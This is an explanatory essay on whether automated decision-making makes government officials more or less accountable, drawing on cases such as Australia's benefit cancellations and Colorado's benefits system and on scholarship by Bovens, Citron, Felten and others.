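# Does automated decision-making make government officials more or less answerable?

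## What answering for a decision involves, and what automation changes

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to decide, or help an official decide, what happens to a particular person, such as whether she receives a benefit, a visa, bail or a grant. Answerability, which academics usually call accountability, is the official's duty to explain that decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Scholars disagree about whether software makes it easier or harder to hold officials to this duty.

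People who claim unemployment benefit in Australia must look for jobs, attend appointments and carry out other set tasks. In 2018 the government introduced a largely automated scheme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, to penalise those who did not. Claimants collected demerit points, and those who kept failing moved into a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure could end the payment. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, then considered whether the claimant had a reasonable excuse. An official who found no reasonable excuse recorded the failure, and the computer cancelled the payment at once. The claimant then had to wait four weeks and apply again.

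Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which an official who found no excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. A claimant might, for instance, have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. Nobody changed the software, and by July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their income support. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful.

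It is hard to say who owed those people an explanation. The official at Services Australia had ruled only on the excuse. The programmers had built software that followed the law of 2018 on this point. Australian law treats a computer's decision in such cases as the decision of the department's Secretary, the civil servant who heads it. The department's policy staff had assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do.

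The Secretary did have to answer to others besides the claimants. The Secretary gave a statement to a Senate committee in February 2025, and the Ombudsman questioned both agencies, though he could only recommend changes. In August 2026, Simon Duggan wrote as Secretary in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failure would stay paused until safeguards were in place, probably until early 2027. He also repeated a government promise to involve people in key parts of the decision.

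### Information, debate, consequences

Later writers on government algorithms have borrowed their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens complained that the word had come to stand for almost anything good in government. He narrowed it to a relation between an actor, meaning an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

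The relation usually has three stages. In the information stage, the actor tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, why. In the debate stage, the forum can question whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum judges, and consequences may follow, such as a fine, a disciplinary measure, a blocked decision, a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation.

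"Overseer", a plainer word than "forum", covers whoever the official answers to, whether a claimant, an appeal body, a court, an auditor, an ombudsman, a legislature or the voters. Their powers differ. A claimant can ask questions and object, but generally needs an appeal body or a court to turn the objection into a binding judgement. An ombudsman can investigate and criticise but usually cannot enforce, and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens therefore requires only that the actor *may* face consequences, not that the overseer who found the fault must impose them.

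Publication alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. An agency that posts its source code on a website informs no one in particular, and readers may never question the agency or have any power to act on its answers. Bovens counts open government as only a precondition of accountability.

He also describes the "problem of many hands", which the Australian case illustrates. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider can seldom tell who did what. An overseer can respond by holding the whole organisation liable, making the person at the top answer for everyone below, or working out each individual's share. Australian law takes the second approach when it attributes the computer's decisions to the Secretary. This settles whose decision it is in law, but an overseer who wants to know how the mistake came about still has to look at what happened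 below the Secretary.

### Three kinds of system

Software cannot be the actor in this relation. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Madalina Busuioc (2020) applies Bovens's stages to algorithms and places responsibility with the people who build, buy and use them. How much those people can explain depends partly on the kind of software. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government systems into five classes, grouped into three broader kinds.

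A coded-rule system applies rules that people have written out, such as an income limit. Florida, Texas and California run public benefits this way. Programmers turn the eligibility policy into code, and the software applies it to each applicant's details. These systems have typically failed because somebody coded a rule wrongly. The logic is readable, although thousands of interacting rules can be too much for any one person to follow.

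A scoring model is a statistical model, fitted to past cases, that gives each new case a number. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its method, logistic regression, multiplies each recorded fact about a family by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A fitting procedure, rather than an official, chose the weights so that the probabilities would agree as closely as possible with what happened in the county's earlier cases. An auditor can still read the weights and see which facts raise a score. With other scoring models, such as deep neural networks, even experts cannot trace how the inputs produce the score. Rystrøm and colleagues classify these models separately because auditors have to test them from outside.

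A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces answers, summaries or classifications. New York City used one in MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, which wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An outside company usually trains the model, so the agency that must answer for its output has little control over the training data or the design. Some governments are starting to connect language models to their databases so that they can carry out several steps by themselves. Estonia is rebuilding its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, to work this way.

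Any of these systems can decide alone or advise an official. Full automation is already routine where the rules are precise and there are many cases. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands, computers decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Civil servants handle the rest, such as tax returns that the software flags as possible fraud and benefit cases involving children born abroad.

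In a mixed system, the software recommends and an official makes or signs the decision. Busuioc considers this the more common arrangement in the public sector. An overseer has to examine both how the software produced its recommendation and what the official did with it. A signature is weak evidence that the official weighed the recommendation, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

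The Australian scheme fits neither description neatly. A person made the finding about the excuse, and the software produced the result from it. Nobody made the choice that Parliament had added in 2022, which should have come between those two steps.

### Where discretion goes

That choice is an example of discretion, the room a rule leaves an official to choose between outcomes. An official has a good deal of discretion when the rule uses "may" and very little when it uses "must". In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how discretion changed as two large Dutch agencies computerised.

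One of them awarded student grants. Its officers were once "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion. They knew many of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that he could pay for his own education.

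Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But an agency that automates one step has to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a "screen-level" bureaucracy. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that staff merely typed in the forms, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own details and other agencies' databases supplied the rest, so the typing jobs started to disappear too. In the resulting "system-level" bureaucracy, no official handles ordinary cases. The staff design and link the systems, manage production, or deal with questions and complaints.

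Speeding fines, the other example, changed in the same way from 1990. A police officer could once let a driver off with a reprimand, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Cameras and a central collection agency replaced this discretion with a fixed amount for each offence, whatever the circumstances.

Automation removed some discretion but moved much of it to system designers and the legal and policy staff who work with them. Laws contain vague terms, and these people must settle what the terms mean, once for everybody, before a computer can apply them. The designers of the Dutch student finance system, for example, built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the software, but an administrative court rejected that reading. A mistaken line of code affects every student to whom it applies, not just those who came to one prejudiced grants officer's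 desk, but an overseer who finds the mistake can have it corrected for all of them. Bovens and Zouridis asked to whom the designers are accountable for such choices, and observed that nobody had openly debated whether the change was desirable.

Zouridis and Bovens have since qualified this account in work with Marlies van Eck. They cite research in which inspectors kept some discretion despite the software, and another study that found discretion hidden at the operational level, whereas the 2002 article had said it moved elsewhere. They also count data analysts among those who hold discretion, because the patterns analysts find help determine which cases an official looks at. Formally, ministers and senior managers remain in charge and must approve each new application.

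That formal control can be weak. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, used Home Office travel data to look for child benefit claimants who had moved abroad. In a pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. For the wider rollout the authority had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. In *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament, found that operational-level staff had made this decision without a formal risk assessment, and that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The authority opened 23,794 enquiries. The auditors estimate that 38% of these cases were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or were removed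 once staff checked payroll records. The decision to move the check was not about any particular claimant, but it made eligible parents more likely to lose money.

The tax authority had also suspended each payment before asking for evidence. This conflicts with due process, the legal duty to give notice and a fair chance to object before taking away something a person is entitled to. Since March 2026 claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. Bovens and Zouridis saw a different threat to due process, which they call "digital rigidity". A program may be unable to take account of a fact that matters to the justice of a case, such as the missing road sign.

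### The dispute and the steps

Some people, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, believe that automation makes officials more answerable because software can leave written rules, logs and repeatable outputs. An overseer can check these in a way that they can't check an official's mind.

Others believe automation makes officials less answerable. They argue that secrecy, complexity and the number of cases prevent people from checking decisions in practice, and that officials can now blame a machine. The legal scholar Danielle Citron made an early version of this argument in 2008, when she proposed "technological due process" to restore the protections that automation had eroded.

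Both sides can cite the Australian cancellations. The amended law was public and the software did the same thing every time, yet the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that quality checks at both agencies missed the error, and that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations took too long to pause the cancellations after noticing the problem. But the records have since been useful. The department is searching the data in its systems for people it may owe compensation, and planned to send the first invitations to claim in October 2026.

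Automation may well help an overseer at one step and hinder at another, so the steps are best taken in order. The overseer has to learn that a machine took part, read its rules and reconstruct how it reached the decision. For a debate to follow, someone must give reasons that the claimant can contest. The overseer may also need to test the whole caseload, because one file seldom reveals unequal treatment, and to check whether the official who signed did any of the deciding. The last step is imposing consequences, which requires deciding who should bear them. At every step, automation should be compared with human officials as they work in practice, including those who gave women smaller grants because the women could sew.

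## Technological due process: the 2008 argument and its critics

American law protects people from arbitrary decisions by government agencies in two ways. People can usually have a hearing when an agency decides their case, and the public can usually comment on a general rule before an agency adopts it. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, and that the people they affect get neither protection.

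### Hearings for cases, comments on rules

Two Supreme Court cases about taxes distinguished decisions about particular people from general rules. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the Court held that due process entitled property owners to a hearing when they faced a special tax because of their particular circumstances. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it refused a hearing to people who objected to a tax that fell on everybody. Justice Holmes thought it impractical to give each person a direct voice in a rule that applied to more than a few. Congress later created a substitute for these hearings, under which an agency must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them when it issues the final version.

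Citron then argues that programmers can change the meaning of an agency's rules when they translate them into code. For example, the law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, which help people on low incomes buy food. But it makes six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer who codes the three-month limit and leaves out the exceptions has in effect made a new rule. The software applies that rule to every applicant, though nobody published it or asked for comments on it.

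In "Technological Due Process" (2008), Danielle Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who has lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the streets. Federal law treats her as homeless despite the stay with her sister, because it was temporary and lasted less than ninety days. That status may entitle her to more food stamps. When a caseworker enters her details, the state's computer also asks whether she is a "beggar", a question no law requires, and then decides that she is not homeless.

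The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, a programmer may have wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives, or her answer to the "beggar" question may have counted against her. If the mistake was about her own circumstances, she should have had a hearing, and if it was in the rule, the public should have had a chance to comment. She cannot find out which kind of mistake it was, so she does not know which protection the state denied her.

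A claimant can still appeal to a hearing officer, an official who reviews the agency's decisions. But she needs to know what to argue against, and Colorado's system often gave no more explanation than "Eligibility Denied". One family received 71 conflicting notices about its health cover in six months. The hearing officer may also be inclined to trust the computer, and the law does not disqualify officers for that as it does for a personal connection with a claimant.

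Courts would also have difficulty reviewing a rule that exists only in code. American judges review an agency's decision on the record that the agency made at the time, and they reject reasons that officials think of later. Programmers seldom record why they coded a rule in a particular way. In principle, therefore, a court should give such a rule no deference. But Citron expects these rules to receive more deference in practice than properly made ones, because they are so hard to see.

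### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

Her main evidence is the Colorado Benefits Management System, a coded-rule system that the state launched in September 2004. It handled food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into "decision tables", and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. Colorado tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it across the state.

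From then until April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The federal government claimed back more than $10 million in food stamps that Colorado should not have issued.

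The system made up to 11,000 errors a month, even though caseworkers reviewed its results and issued the final decisions. Some caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around its faults, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The fictitious data may have helped claimants at the time, but it also falsified the files that an overseer would later have to rely on.

Corrections could be slow. In May 2005 the *Denver Post* reported that the unlawful limits were causing trouble for a cancer survivor, but the programmers did not remove the limits until March 2007. The system also had no audit trail. EDS had not designed it to keep a history of each case, and it could not list the people whose benefits it had ended.

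Colorado's error rate for food stamps was about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. These figures are good evidence against this system, but they aren't a comparison of people with computers, because other states also used computers to run their benefits. The 2005 figure also comes from the first full year after a rushed launch.

Citron could count the wrong rules because the programmers had written down their corrections. She requested the decision tables and accompanying notes under the state's open-records law, and received "release notes" that described each fix. The notes let her compare the old rule with the statute it broke and see when the programmers had changed the rule.

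That is a considerable concession to those who, like Felten, expect software to leave better evidence than people do, because nobody could have counted the wrong rules that caseworkers in Colorado's 64 counties applied from memory.

This concession has limits. Release notes record only the mistakes that somebody has already found, and Citron did not receive the tables themselves, where she might have looked for others. Her count also came too late for people who needed to appeal in 2005. She suspects that the failure was discovered because it was so large. The errors led to lawsuits, which forced officials to spend heavily on finding the bad rules. A system with fewer bad rules might have gone on applying them unnoticed. The notes show that an overseer can check software, but in Colorado nobody did so thoroughly until a large-scale failure forced them to.

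### What it is worth to examine the code

A claimant could try to expose a bad rule by asking for an expert to examine the software at her hearing. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by applying a balancing test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, and how much the extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, against the government's interests, including the cost.

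Suppose the expert's review costs $200,000 and a faulty rule costs the claimant $600 a year. A court that considers only her case will weigh $200,000 against $600 and refuse the review. But if the rule also costs 999 other people $600 a year, all 1,000 will benefit at almost no extra cost once the expert has found the fault and a programmer has corrected it. The court should then weigh $200,000 against a benefit of $600,000 in the first year alone.

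The cost of ordinary hearings grows as fast as their benefit, so holding more of them does not make them better value. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about nine temporarily suspended pupils, the Supreme Court did not require schools to hold full evidentiary hearings. Nine hearings would have cost little, but schools would have had to pay for one at every future suspension. If a hearing costs $1,000 and protects an interest worth $600, a thousand hearings cost $1 million and protect $600,000. A review of software costs about the same however many people the software affects, so in the example it pays for itself within a year if the faulty rule affects at least 334 people.

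Citron therefore wants courts to keep the *Mathews* test but apply it to all the cases a program will decide. This is partly persuasive, but the example assumes that the program has a fault, and a court has to decide before the expert has looked. If the chance of a fault is one in four, the expected benefit in the first year is $150,000, which is less than the review costs. Over two years it is $300,000, before any discount for the delay. The claimant also has to show that the rule probably affects many others, and an agency without an audit trail may be unable to tell her how many.

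Citron argues that programming mistakes happen all the time and are therefore foreseeable, although an agency might call them accidents for which people can sue afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted that remedy in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), when prison guards negligently lost goods that a prisoner had ordered by post. The state could not have foreseen the loss, so it could not have held a hearing beforehand. Citron compares programming mistakes with *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), in which a mental hospital admitted a man as a voluntary patient although he could not give informed consent. The Court held that the hospital could have foreseen the problem and should have held a hearing first.

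### Citron's remedies

Some of Citron's proposals would help individual claimants:

- Every system would keep an audit trail of the facts, the rule it applied at each step and the people who entered the information, so that the agency could give proper reasons.
- Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias.
- Officers who relied on the computer's findings would have to explain in writing which ones they had used.

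Others would make up for the missing public comment:

- Vendors would publish their source code, and the federal government could refuse to fund systems whose code was secret.
- Independent policy experts would write test suites, which are sets of invented cases with known right answers. Agencies would run them before the launch, during the rollout and whenever the policy changed.
- Agencies would look for ways to involve the public, such as boards on which interested groups could comment on a system's design and testing.

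Citron would also keep some decisions away from software. If the law says that an official "may" do something, or lets people plead circumstances that a programmer could not anticipate, the agency should leave the decision to a person. It should also hesitate to automate policies that have never gone through public comment. But she prefers automation to human discretion where consistency matters more, or where prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias, and she thinks it could eliminate persistent errors that people make.

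The Australian cancellations are a useful check on Citron's list, partly because she took several of its ideas from Australian guidance. When Parliament changed "must" to "may" in 2022, it gave the signal that Citron treats as a reason not to automate. A test suite might also have caught the error if it had included a case of someone who had no reasonable excuse but deserved leniency. An audit trail alone would have helped less, because it would have shown that the software was still applying the old rule, but someone would have had to compare that rule with the new law.

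### Whether existing law is enough

Some of her critics doubt that due process needs rebuilding. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that agencies could use machine learning, the technique of fitting models to data, within existing legal doctrines, including due process.

Several court cases support them, although the agencies lost. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes one from Arkansas, where nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers. It recorded an amputee as having "no foot problems". Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued on behalf of people whose care the state had cut, and drew on Citron's 2008 article to draft the complaint.

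A federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain the reasons for them. A state judge later ordered it to stop using the algorithm because it had not explained, when consulting the public on the change, that an automated system would replace human decision-makers. The first ruling enforced the protections people have in individual cases and the second those that apply to general rules, both of which Citron had feared software would bypass.

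Courts have also been able to address problems that affect more people than the one bringing the case. Idaho used a budget tool to allocate home care, and more than 18% of the records behind it contained incomplete or unbelievable information. A federal court found that the tool arbitrarily deprived people of their property rights and that the notices of cuts gave no explanation. It urged the two sides to agree on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, which would help everyone in the programme.

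Some claims have succeeded even where the government invoked secrecy for national security. Citron had expected the *Mathews* test to rule out hearings about the "No Fly" list, a federal list of people barred from commercial aircraft. In 2014 a court held that the list violated the due process rights of thirteen Americans and told the government to devise new procedures. The government then had to tell the thirteen whether they were on the list, and seven were not.

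The best reply to Coglianese and Lehr is that these victories took a lot of work. De Liban found the faults in the Arkansas algorithm by comparing its code and handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help. In court he asked the algorithm's author to check one plaintiff's case by hand, and the author found a mistake. By then, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the case had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. Courts can deal with a bad algorithm under existing law, but few claimants have a lawyer who can do this work, and under most of Citron's remedies they would not need one.

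### A human decision or a well-calibrated one

Another possible remedy is to give people a right to have a human decide their case. European data protection law grants this right, with exceptions, for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a step in the same direction in 2016, when it held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community.

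In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a human decide. He considers four possible grounds for the right and finds that none justifies it in general: that people are more accurate overall, that individuals have an interest in taking part and offering reasons, that machines fail to reason or to treat people as individuals, and that automated decisions harm society. Because people design and build the machines, they always take part in a decision at some point, so the main question for Huq is when they do.

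Preferring human judgement can lead to worse results. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on human judgement and found defective pipes much less often.

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a risk score well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that, for example, about 20 out of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% do what the score predicts. Huq gives the phrase a wider meaning that includes due process, privacy and equality. He would also not use machines for moral judgements or where there is nothing suitable to predict. An employer with no good measure of job performance, for instance, should not use a machine to evaluate its staff.

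His objection does little to weaken technological due process, because Citron never asked for a person to decide every case. Colorado's caseworkers signed the decisions, and she took their failure as a sign that adding a person may achieve very little. Calibration would not have helped much in Colorado either, because the limits on cancer patients' Medicaid were unlawful rules, not predictions that could be calibrated.

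Statistical calibration is also a property of many decisions together, so a system that is accurate on average can still make a mistake that harms an individual. Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed a person to review the decision, even if a machine made it first. If the due process part of Huq's right guarantees such a review, his proposal is similar to Citron's.

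### Procedure as box-ticking

In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Ari Waldman (2019) raises the more troubling objection that organisations could adopt all these safeguards without becoming any fairer. He lists Citron's remedies among many proposals that rely on procedure, along with impact assessments and rights to an explanation.

He bases this on research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman into how American companies responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Many of them introduced ineffective training, toothless policies and diversity offices with little power. Judges came to accept these as signs that a company was obeying the law, even where it had made little progress towards equality. Waldman expects much the same to happen with automated decisions. An organisation could, for example, assess the risks of its algorithm and then use the paperwork to defend itself against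 complaints from the people it harmed.

He would judge systems by their results. Independent experts would test them for equality, privacy and other values, and no one could use a system that failed. His model for this testing is a project by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women and the fewest with lighter-skinned men.

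Much of Waldman's evidence comes from companies, and he gives no example of an agency that adopted Citron's remedies and found them useless. Public agencies also face auditors, legislators and open-records requests. Still, the danger he describes is real, as the failed quality checks in Australia showed.

The objection also applies to his own remedy, since an audit is a procedure and a vendor may learn how to pass it. Citron had already noticed this problem with her test suites, and she suggested that agencies might keep the details confidential and said they should keep adding new cases. Her proposal resembles his in that she wanted government contracts to require a vendor's system to pass the tests before a state accepted it. But the woman in Colorado would not learn from an audit of results why the computer had classified her as not homeless, so she would still need an audit trail and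 a proper notice.

### Whether repairing procedure is enough

Twelve years after her article, Citron decided that better procedure might not be enough. She and Ryan Calo, another law professor, still support the earlier project, but they think it leaves out the more basic question of why agencies should have so much power.

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Courts allow Congress to delegate much of this power to agencies because the world is too complicated for legislators to manage alone. Agencies can build expertise, consider particular circumstances and respond to change. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up these advantages when it relies on software that its officials can neither explain nor adapt. Congress could just as well hire the software company itself. Even if the agency gave perfect notice and fair hearings, it would still have lost the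 expertise and discretion that justified its authority.

They find support in how officials have responded to challenges to their systems. Arkansas officials admitted they did not know how their algorithm worked. When lawyers questioned the staff who had built Idaho's budget tool, each staff member said someone else was responsible. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system to accuse at least 34,000 people of fraud in two years. The agency reversed 70% of its fraud cases after reviewing them.

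Calo and Citron also disagree with Coglianese and Lehr about this. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a machine-learning system always has one, because somebody must choose its objective function, the quantity the system is set up to maximise. Calo and Citron doubt that a numerical target is anything like an instruction to an official. They also think that Coglianese and Lehr confuse the legal test for delegation with the reasons for allowing it.

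Calo and Citron propose that an agency adopt a technology only if it strengthens the reasons for giving the agency power, for example by helping the agency plan. They do not want to abolish agencies or ban them from using software. They believe that agencies have automated largely because legislatures underfunded them.

They acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The cases that reach court are probably among the worst, although many more may be undiscovered. Most of their examples come from state agencies, while their constitutional argument concerns federal ones. Judges stopped several of these systems, which suggests that oversight can work. They also accept that officials could become experts in the software they use, but are sceptical after two decades of failures.

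An agency that automates its decisions could still keep its expertise if discretion moved to system designers and policy staff, as it did in the Dutch agencies, and those people understood both the policy and the code. The agency would have to make sure that they did, and employing its own programmers would not be enough. Colorado's state programmers wrote the decision tables themselves, and a 2005 review by the consultancy Deloitte blamed the incorrect rules partly on programmers who had misinterpreted the policy.

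## How answerable human decision-makers are to begin with

Officials in Colorado and Australia lost track of what their software was doing. But whether automation made them less answerable depends on how well an overseer could have checked the same decisions if people had made them unaided. Much of the best evidence about human decisions concerns American judges who hear asylum and disability claims.

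### What an overseer can do with an algorithm

In *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a blog post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten wrote that he tended to believe algorithms increase accountability, though he had heard social scientists treat the opposite as obvious. Suppose an official awards a benefit and an overseer suspects her of bias against a disadvantaged group. The overseer can ask her to explain her decision, but she may lie, or sincerely but wrongly believe that she was fair.

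If an algorithm made the decision, the overseer can check whether it received any information about the applicant's group, and can rerun it with only that field changed to see whether the result differs. He can also collect statistics on how its results vary between groups. Felten accepts that algorithms raise hard problems, but thinks that anyone who wants to know how a decision was made is better off with an algorithm than with a person.

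One reader who commented on the post noted that an algorithm that never receives the applicant's group may still infer it from a combination of other facts, in which case the first two checks will reveal little. Another recalled an aunt, a biology professor, who handed over her students' marks and asked how to weight each test so that certain students would get the grades she wanted. Anyone could have inspected the resulting formula and re-run it without finding out that she had started from the grades, so an overseer also needs to know how the weights were chosen.

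Researchers can collect statistics on decisions made by humans as well as by software. With software, they can also re-run a case with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, at least if the system gives the same output for the same input. They can't do this with an official, who can't be made to forget the first meeting with the applicant.

### Secrecy as a choice

Felten believes the problem behind complaints about opaque algorithms is usually that someone is keeping the algorithm or its data secret. A decision given without an explanation is opaque whether a person or a machine made it. Secrecy is therefore an organisation's choice, and using computers does not require it. He would let organisations keep some parts secret when they have good reason and make them reveal the rest.

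Several readers objected that organisations often adopt algorithms to avoid blame, because an algorithm gives officials an excuse to refuse exceptions and makes their decisions seem authoritative. Felten agreed that people use algorithms this way, but replied that calling algorithms inherently unaccountable only makes the excuse more convincing. One reader answered that a lack of accountability can be practically inevitable in a given political setting without being inherent to algorithms.

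Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) helps explain why organisations so often choose secrecy. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has interests of their own. Here the public is the principal, and the agency and the company that built its system are the agents. They usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Either may be true, but they would also want secrecy if the system were biased or carelessly built, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason is the real one while the system stays secret.

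Cofone and Strandburg would therefore require the decision-maker to start by disclosing error rates, which are of little use to cheats or competitors. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group, or were mostly of one kind, such as wrongful refusals, the decision-maker would have to disclose more or justify not doing so.

This is compatible with Felten's argument, but it means the advantage he describes depends on somebody having the power to overrule the agency. John Millington, another of Felten's readers, similarly wrote, in effect, that if he has no power over an official, it makes no difference to him whether she decides by algorithm or on a whim.

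### Government as an algorithm

Cary Coglianese and Lehr had earlier argued that machine learning fits within existing law. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) compare machine learning with human judgement. They define an algorithm as any series of steps that leads to a result. By this definition, the human brain runs on algorithms, and so do legislatures, courts and agencies when they follow their procedures.

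These human algorithms have well-known faults. People forget things, get tired, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and have racial prejudices. They can keep only a handful of variables in mind at once. In groups they may agree too readily or leave the work to others. Coglianese and Lai, in a shorter essay for The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, cite an estimate that about half of all organisational decisions fail. As an example of delay, they note that in early 2022 the American tax authority estimated that it still had as many as 35 million of the previous year's returns to process, and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to deal with them.

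They conclude that an agency should ask whether a digital system would work better than what it has now, and that the answer varies by case. The agency must be able to state its goal precisely, have relevant and recent data, and test whether the system is an improvement.

This is a sensible way to choose between a person and a machine, but it mostly compares their speed, accuracy and consistency. A system could do better on all three and still leave a claimant with nobody to question. Calling both the person and the machine algorithms also obscures the difference that matters most to Felten, that an overseer cannot read or re-run an official's reasoning.

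### The same claim before different judges

In American immigration courts, a clerk assigns each asylum case to a judge at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used this to test how much the outcome depends on the judge. If two judges in the same court each hear many applicants from the same country, random assignment should give them similar mixes of strong and weak claims, so they should grant asylum at similar rates.

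"Refugee Roulette", a study of the US asylum system, analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. It also covered 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who handle some claims at an earlier stage, and decisions at two levels of appeal. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88%. In one regional office, some asylum officers accepted no Chinese applicants while others accepted as many as 68%. A judge's gender and previous career were also strongly associated with an applicant's chances.

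If the two Miami judges had heard the same 100 Colombians and kept to these rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83. If each claim has one correct answer, at least one judge would have been wrong in each of those cases. The statistics cannot show which judge was wrong, so they are of limited use to an applicant trying to prove that her own refusal was a mistake.

The gaps between judges have lasted. TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that publishes data on federal agencies, updates the figures for each judge every year. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over about six years and a colleague in 4.8%. These are the extremes in a large court, and most judges differ less. Some judges also now hear specialised types of case, so assignment is less random than it was. But TRAC's *Asylum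 Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) notes that New York's range was already almost as wide in 2007, when the court had fewer than half as many judges.

Judges who hear appeals about disability benefits also differ in how they decide. TRAC's *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts* compared judges within the same hearing offices, using nearly two million claims. In *Social Security Disability* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a statistical model of decisions from 2007 to 2015. The model held constant the claimant's age and impairment, whether she had a representative, the hearing office, local unemployment and other factors. The auditors then estimated how different judges would treat a claim that was average in all these respects.

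The chance of success differed by 46 percentage points between a strict judge and a generous one. The auditors compared judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a few unusual judges could not account for the gap. FEDweek, a news service for federal managers, gives the range as 37% to 82%. Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Disability ALJ Statistics & Approval Rates*, which compiles official data on 1,150 judges up to September 2025, reports approval rates from under 40% to over 90%, but these more recent figures are cruder because they do not adjust for differences between the claims.

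The officials who run the disability programme told GAO that the variation was unsurprising, because the cases are complex and judges have discretion. This is a good reason not to apply the results to every kind of decision. An asylum judge has to decide whether to believe the applicant, whereas many coded-rule systems only compare an income with a limit, and people would presumably agree much more often about that comparison.

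### What officials know about their own reasons

An overseer can ask a judge to explain a surprising decision, but the judge may not know the full answer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Participants in the experiments they reviewed were sometimes unaware of something that had affected their response, or knew about it but did not realise it had affected them.

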